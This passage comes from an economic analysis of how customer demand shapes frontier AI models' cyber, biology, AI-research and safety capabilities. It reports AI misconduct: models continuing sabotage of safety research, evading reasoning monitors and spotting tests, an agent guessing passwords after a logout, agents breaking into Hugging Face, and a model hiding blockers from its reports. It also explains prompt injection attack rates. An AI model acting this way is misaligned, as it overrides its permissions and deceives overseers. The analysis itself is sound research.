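Later figures show the same shortage. In October, Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scanning had found another 5,500. Punto Informatico reports that over 9,300 patches had followed, equal to about 7% of the flaws found. The partners' number comes from a survey that only 33 organisations answered. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, but organisations that had found many flaws may have been more willing to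 answer.

For open-source software, Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repaired flaws in early September. By November the number was 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers who had not yet repaired them, so about 4% of the flaws known to maintainers were recorded as repaired. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject, since he works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but his count comes from Anthropic's own entries.

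The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. By then, Stenberg had received 45 reports for curl. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he confirmed six as minor. That is far worse than Anthropic's checks in May would suggest, though curl is an unusually hard case. Each mistaken report takes time a volunteer could have spent on a repair.

Credits lowered the cost of finding flaws, which was already the cheap part of the work. A count of flaws found also makes better publicity than a count of repairs, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that effort will move towards whatever is easier to count. Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it promised to move its support gradually from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them. A new $35 million credit fund covers repairs to widely used projects.

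But in October Anthropic also released a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Garrity objects that this passes the checking on to the people Glasswing was meant to help.

### What the blocks cost

The extra safeguards on Fable 5 include classifiers, which detect and block certain requests. In the version Anthropic describes for Opus 5, a small program examines the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the older Opus 4.8 handles it, so the customer gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

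Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious and admitted that they would catch harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but could intervene much more often for technical customers. On FrontierBench, a test of 74 difficult command-line tasks in software, science and engineering, they flagged 42% of Fable 5's calls, and 26% of its attempts had at least one flagged call. The figures for Opus 5 were 5% and 4%. Some of these flags may have been for biology rather than cyber, because the test includes computational biology, which Anthropic also restricts.

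The scores allow a rough estimate of the cost. Fable 5 scored 33.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%. Suppose that Fable 5 did only as well as Opus 4.8 in the attempts with blocks, and that those tasks were no harder than the others. Its score $f$ without any blocks then follows from

$$0.74f + 0.26\times 18.7 = 33.7,$$

which gives about 39%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% and triggered no classifiers. By this estimate the blocks cost Fable 5 about five points and put it behind a rival that it would otherwise have beaten. They explain only about half of its gap to Opus 5, which scored 44.4%.

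A developer can therefore lose coding customers because its model is too good at cyber tasks. Suppose coding earns a company $10 billion a year and needless blocks drive away 1% of that revenue, or $100 million. If cyber skill earns the company less than that, it makes more money by leaving the skill out, so commercial incentives can favour a less dangerous model even if the company doesn't care about attacks.

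Opus 5 seems to be an example, but a weaker one than it appears from the 42% and 5% figures, because Anthropic changed the rules as well as the training. It let every Opus 5 customer search for flaws in source code, but kept blocking searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to do. Its reason for allowing source code searches was commercial, as it wanted to help coding customers write more secure software. But Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding these flaws, so leaving out cyber training can't be what made it safe to allow the searches.

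Classifiers can also improve. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer cyber requests. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic calls its most capable for cybersecurity. Anthropic claims that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is right, a company can keep the dangerous skill in its model and annoy fewer customers, so the commercial case for leaving the skill out weakens as classifiers improve.

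Some of the drawbacks will remain. Customers who want Mythos itself must, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. A bank or hospital may dislike this more than having an occasional request blocked.

### Whether restriction is marketing

Critics suspect that limited releases are mostly advertising. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing the details.

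The restriction attracted customers. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's promotional page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* uses the model's skill at attacks to sell defence, and includes a chart in which only Mythos takes full control of a system. Anthropic has a reason to make the danger sound large, because it both warns of the danger and sells protection from it.

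Anthropic also gave up little by waiting, so its restraint is weak evidence of a sincere concern for safety. It released Fable 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and its revenue kept growing rapidly in the meantime.

But the marketing explanation doesn't fit well with what happened next. Independent tests support the claim about exploitation, but not the one about discovery. Epoch AI, which shares some of Schneier's doubts about discovery, still concluded that the Mythos models' cyber skill was more than hype. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 with blocks that lowered its score on a coding test, and published the result. A company interested only in publicity could have announced a dangerous model and then sold it with light safeguards. Most likely, Anthropic was worried about misuse and also found that expressing the worry was good marketing.

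The US government also influenced who could use Mythos 5. US export controls made the model unavailable for a time after its release in June, and Anthropic later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

### Prizes, purchasing and public tests

If private demand rewards finding flaws more than repairing them, outsiders could try to make repair pay more. The US defence research agency DARPA did this with its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Its rules gave more credit for a working repair than for a discovery. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million. DARPA reported that in the final round the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11. An average task cost about $152.

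These measured results show a far higher share of repairs than Anthropic's ledger, but the two are not really comparable, because the contest's repairs had to satisfy a grader rather than a busy maintainer with their own preferences about the code. The teams built their systems largely around existing commercial models, so the prize shows what people can do with those models when they are paid for repairs. It does not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic changed their own training because of it.

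Government purchasing could have a larger effect, but not necessarily a protective one. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and defends American ones, chose to use Mythos Preview, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. The Defense Department had recently blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. US officials also urged that several large banks get access. A government that buys cyber skill for both spying and defence rewards developers for both, and CNAS expects some agencies to press developers to remove restrictions. Nobody seems to have measured how such purchases affect training.

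Of these measures, subsidies for defenders have the best-documented effects, though the evidence is about flaws rather than models. Glasswing's credits coincided with a large rise in recorded flaws, but far fewer were repaired. The success of Claude Security's customers suggests that paying maintainers for their time would achieve more than providing further credits. Anthropic's original cash donations were $4 million, or 4% of the value of the credits.

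Public tests may be the cheapest way to influence developers, who tend to improve what well-known scores measure. Those scores currently measure mostly attack. Of the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM deals explicitly with defence, and it asks models to write rules for detecting intruders, not to repair code. One of Anthropic's own tests used to report results in simulated dollars stolen. A respected test of repairs would give developers a defensive score to compete over, but someone would first have to find a reliable way to grade repairs.

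## Biology, automated AI research and safety properties

Cyber skill seems to be largely a by-product of the coding ability that customers pay for. Demand affects biology, automated AI research and safety properties differently.

### Biology as product and danger

The likely customers for biological skill are drug and biotechnology companies, universities, and the firms that supply them with software. Some of these customers also help AI developers measure the skill. Benchling and LatchBio, which make software for biologists, wrote tests of useful skill that Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, worked with Anthropic to test whether the model could contribute to new biological weapons. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic has also been buying more biology environments. But without separate revenue figures, this market is hard to compare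 with the one for coding.

One of Dyno's tests measures a skill that is both commercially valuable and potentially dangerous. Since 2018, Dyno has given the test to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They receive a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment, and have two to three hours to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. On average, Opus 5 did better than three quarters of these people at both parts. A drug company would want to hire someone who could do this. Anthropic treats the same result as an early sign, though not a sufficient one, that a model could help to design a toxin or enhance a pathogen.

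Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon. It crosses the upper one if it could replace the few specialists whose expertise is the main obstacle to developing a new weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed only the lower threshold.

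The table shows some of the scores, in percent. The benchmarks in the first four rows test skills that Anthropic sells. The benchmark in the last row tests knowledge of virology, and experts average 22.1% on it.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-analysis problems that human experts could not solve | 34.1 | 42.4 | 46.5 | 49.4 |
| Designing proteins | 21.2 | 32.0 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
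| Organic chemistry | 40.6 | 50.4 | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 62.3 | 59.6 | 66.7 | 61.1 |
| Virology questions with images | 45 | 47 | 56 | 59 |

Anthropic reports nine scores for commercial life-science skills, and on seven of them the four models rank in the same order as they do on virology. General progress could produce this pattern, as it would in almost any set of tests. But the scores are no evidence that Anthropic has found a way to improve the useful skill without the dangerous one.

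Opus 5 also reached Anthropic's level of concern on two long tasks about obtaining a virus, scoring 0.80 and 0.87 against a threshold of 0.80. Another test measured whether the model could design DNA that gets past screening by DNA synthesis companies. It succeeded with at least one method for 7 of 10 pathogens, below the 10 of 10 at which Anthropic's lowest level of concern begins.

### Why Anthropic ranks Mythos 5 higher

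Opus 5 equals or beats Mythos 5 on most of these tests, yet Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the stronger model for developing new weapons. Anthropic's main evidence is a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11.

Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. One attempt ended with 17 unranked designs, after the model gave up on avoiding GDF-11, and the other produced nothing. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tends to build elaborate checks and then spend hours repairing them instead of doing the main task.

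Three runs are weak evidence for a ranking. Anthropic also ran a longer version of Dyno's RNA test, which adds a little more. Models in that version could learn from eight earlier, graded attempts, and Opus 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on all but one measure.

These results resemble those for cyber. Opus 5 keeps up with Mythos 5 on short tasks that have a definite answer, but falls behind on long tasks that require it to judge what is worth doing. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as excelling at "verifiable, well-scoped tasks", which is what the feasibility-led explanation predicts. Model size may again partly explain the gap.

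The ranking also affected how Anthropic tested and safeguarded Opus 5. Because Anthropic had judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, it skipped expert testing and trials with human participants. Those kinds of evidence were the most likely to have overturned that judgement. Anthropic also gave Opus 5 the same biological protections as Opus 4.8, whereas Fable 5 has extra classifiers that block advanced biological research. A biologist who pays for Opus 5 presumably runs into fewer blocks than one who uses Fable 5.

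Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. As with cyber, Anthropic kept the capability, blocked it in the public version, and gave access to vetted users with beneficial projects. This protects against misuse by ordinary customers better than by governments. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted capability, for instance by stealing the model's weights.

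### Leaving hazardous biology out of training

A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss, two models whose weights it published in 2025. Anthropic's descriptions of how it trained Mythos 5 and Opus 5 mention filtering only in general terms and don't state whether it removed hazardous biology material. If it did, the virology scores suggest that the models still learned much of what that material covers.

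Keeping a model from learning something makes it less useful to customers only if that knowledge has a legitimate use. Anthropic blocks certain information about chemical weapons that has no peaceful purpose, and a model that had never learned it would be no worse for customers. Some knowledge of viruses, however, does have a legitimate use. In Dyno's other test, a model estimates whether 1,000 altered versions of a virus's outer shell would still assemble. The virus is harmless, and gene-therapy companies use it to carry DNA into patients' cells. Working from its general knowledge, Opus 5 did better on this test than a basic application of a specialised protein model. Removing its knowledge of viral shells would therefore damage a skill that Dyno's industry needs.

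To measure how much excluding the hazardous material from training reduces a model's commercial performance, a developer would have to train one version with the material and one without, then compare them on both the commercial and the weapons tests.

### The developer as its own customer

Automated AI research doesn't need outside buyers, and Anthropic limits its sale to them. When a customer asks Fable 5 for help building a frontier language model, for example with the software for a very large training run, a classifier can pass the request to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards, and it also has an obvious interest in not helping its rivals.

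Anthropic's models have kept improving at AI research, even though sales give a developer little reason to work on a skill it refuses to sell. Part of the improvement probably spills over from ordinary coding, but Anthropic's own engineers also want the skill and already use Claude to write most of the company's code.

Anthropic's published threshold for automated AI research is high. A model crosses it in either of two ways:

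- it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five;
- AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress, which Anthropic tests by looking for a sustained doubling of its pace that is due to AI.

Anthropic judged in July that Opus 5 met neither condition. On its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic also looked at how quickly its own staff took up Opus 5. It would have expected faster uptake if the model had been a bigger advance than the scores suggested. This resembles a market test without prices, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic publishes little of its internal data for competitive reasons.

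The individual tests show which research tasks the models do well. Opus 5 made one piece of low-level code run 449 times as fast, and Anthropic counts a 300-fold speed-up on that task as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. On a hard version of a task to make language-model training more efficient, Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold speed-up, compared with 8-fold for Mythos 5. It missed the human standard on a compiler-writing task and a forecasting task. Anthropic no longer relies on this set of tests because recent models pass nearly all of them but still can't replace its researchers.

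Nobody can score a decision about which experiment to run as quickly as a computer can time a program. Anthropic finds the same division in its daily use of AI, which helps mostly with carrying out engineering work and much less with research judgement. Anthropic is both the developer and the customer, so it knows exactly what it wants and can build any training environment it likes. Research judgement still lags, which is good evidence that ease of checking matters even when demand is very strong.

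OpenAI uses a different scale. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as rating GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules defined High as a benefit, compared with 2024, roughly equal to giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. That is much less than replacing the whole research staff. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be High at OpenAI and still fall short of Anthropic's threshold, so the two ratings don't show which company is further ahead.

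### How revenue feeds back into research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's contribution to AI research would make progress speed up by itself, without more staff or more computing for training. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their baseline model it happens when

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

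$A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing to train a model of a given capability. $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ is the capability of the models. Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product describes a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find still better algorithms.

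Suppose the three elasticities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The sum is 0.5 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8, so progress gradually slows unless the developer adds people or computing. If models became twice as useful to researchers, the 0.6 would rise to 1.2 and the sum to 1.1, and progress would accelerate without those additions.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, in the real world, self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the arrival of coding agents. Over 14 points, about a year's progress at the recent pace, 9% compounds to a 3.3-fold gain in productivity and 15% to a 7.1-fold gain, so the shortfall is considerable. But the 9% figure is based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, and it seems to have been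 increasing. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Revenue matters because a shortage of computing or data can weaken the feedback loop in automated AI research. In an extended version of the model, more capable AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for computing and data. Income from a coding product can then speed up automated research, even though its customers never asked for that. The developer would be pursuing its own goal with its customers' money. Extra income helps less if the scarce input is human judgement about what to try next.

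In the model, AI could also get much better at the narrow tasks that make up AI research benchmarks while improving little at most other work. Customers would then have less reason to spend more, and revenue would contribute less.

### Safety properties that customers notice

Businesses let AI agents read email, open web pages and act on what they find. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can hide an instruction in one of those pages, for instance to send the company's internal messages to an outside address. Companies have good reason to care about this weakness and can test agents for it before buying.

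The next table gives Anthropic's figures for how often such attacks succeeded against its models without extra safeguards. The attackers could adapt their methods and try each scenario many times.

| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 0.56% |
| Operating a computer | 7.14% | 2.25% | 0.82% | 0.54% |
| Web browsing | 31.5% | 0.93% | 29.7% | 3.70% |

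The success rate of attacks fell by about 90% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in all three settings. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the browsing attacks succeeded against Opus 5. In a separate test that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and developers, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time against Opus 5 and 20% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

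Targeted work on resisting attacks is a more likely explanation for the browsing results than general progress. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, yet it was almost as easy to fool as Opus 4.8, while the less capable Sonnet 5 resisted nearly every attack. Customers want models that resist attacks, and a program can check whether an attack worked, so the demand-led and feasibility-led explanations both predict rapid improvement.

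Factual accuracy is only partly visible, because a customer notices a false statement only after checking it. On a test of knowledge in 41 subjects, taken without web access, Opus 5 answered 11% more questions correctly than Opus 4.8 but also 6% more incorrectly. It declined to answer less often. The test awards one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong one and gives zero for declining. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

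$$p-(1-p)=2p-1,$$

so answering pays whenever $p$ is above 50%. For a doctor or lawyer, a wrong answer might do four times as much harm as a right one does good, and then the model should stay silent below 80%. A developer that trains towards the test's scoring would get a model that guesses more than such customers want.

Opus 5 did much better on forms of honesty that matter to software teams. It pointed out the flaws Anthropic had planted in datasets, looked up the syntax of unfamiliar commands almost every time, and never took a healthy machine out of service because of confusing evidence. Each of these tests has a clear right answer. It is harder to train a model to recognize when it is unsure of an ordinary fact, and Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training found cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

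### Safety properties that customers can't see

Customers have almost no way to find out whether a model has concealed goals. Developers look for these goals partly by reading the model's written reasoning, which works only if people can follow the text and it reflects what the model is doing.

Anthropic's automated audit found fewer cases than in Opus 4.8 where the reasoning would have surprised someone who had read only the answer, but more cases where the reasoning was hard to follow. Mythos 5 had already moved towards denser text with more jargon. Legible reasoning brings in little revenue, and training that rewards correct final answers doesn't directly reward it.

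The most encouraging evidence comes from a test in which AISI had a model take over a session where it appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 cases (0.1%), compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8 and 13.6% for Mythos 5. Opus 5's reasoning was also inconsistent with its actions less often than that of the other models AISI tested. So a property that customers can't see improved a great deal in a short time.

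When AISI asked Opus 5 to tell real sessions from artificial copies, it was right 95% of the time, more often than any earlier model. AISI warns that its test results may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model that can recognise a test might behave better during it.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and found a receipt that broke two overlapping rules. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The tool's description at that point referred to a grader, although the task had not mentioned one. Such descriptions can be wrong, and this one came from an early version of the model. If this one is right, training with graders had taught the model to think about how someone would score its work, which is the habit behind reward hacking, and its written reasoning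 gave no sign of it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about 27 pages to whether people can monitor the model's written reasoning, including whether the model can control that text or evade a monitor that reads it. According to the passages that Zvi quotes, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested. Zvi adds that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

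### Whether markets supply too little hidden safety

The argument that they do is fairly simple. Suppose a buyer would pay $v$ more for a model without concealed goals, but has only a probability $q$ of being able to tell whether a model qualifies. Suppose also that a court or regulator would impose a penalty $L$ with probability $d$ if the developer neglected the problem. A developer that cares only about profit does the work if it costs less than it brings in:

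$$qv + dL > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost. Take $v = 10$ and $c = 3$, so that the work is well worth doing. If buyers can always see the result, the developer gains 10 and goes ahead. If $q$ is 0.2 and there is no penalty, it gains 2 and doesn't. And $v$ covers only what the buyer would pay, so it leaves out harm to everyone else, which is one of the distortions Acemoglu describes.

*Liability* works through the second term. With $L = 100$ and $d = 0.02$, the developer gains another 2, and the work becomes worthwhile. OpenAI faces some pressure of this kind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general sued the company in June and later asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. But a court usually needs a harm that it can trace to someone. If a model has a hidden goal but has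 not yet acted on it, there is no harm to sue over, and an illegible chain of reasoning makes harm harder to trace.

*Reputation* works by raising $q$. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made a previously hidden property very public. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI put this result in its launch announcement and called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", so it evidently thinks that customers care. However, OpenAI wrote and ran the test itself, after the incident had shown what to test for. Reputation gives companies a much weaker incentive to look for problems that have not yet caused public embarrassment.

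Developers also have their own reason to improve safety properties, because a company that relies on AI agents for its research is exposed to their hidden faults before any customer is. It can also inspect the agents far more closely than a customer can. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

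### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it more often continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

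Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off to the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint. A model should stay within the user's limits, but it also shouldn't give up at the first obstacle, a fault OpenAI calls laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy but also less careful about limits. Customers notice at once when a model gives up, so commercial pressure probably favours persistence. Anthropic saw a similar problem on a small scale when an early version of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service during a task, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

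The decision counts against the view that a company will release anything it can sell. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, and Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 the same day. The decision is weaker evidence that developers protect properties nobody can see, because a business would eventually notice an agent that used services without permission or claimed to have run tests it hadn't. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny at the time, with the Florida lawsuit in progress and a Senate hearing on rogue AI due that week. It kept the underlying model for further training, so it lost some time but not most of its investment.

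The delay lasted less than two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra arrived days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, while OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for business customers. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to the passages Zvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

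That is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The new model may well be more honest than the cancelled one, since OpenAI had time to retrain it. But OpenAI accepted a step backwards from the model customers already had, in a product it promoted for better slides, documents and spreadsheets.
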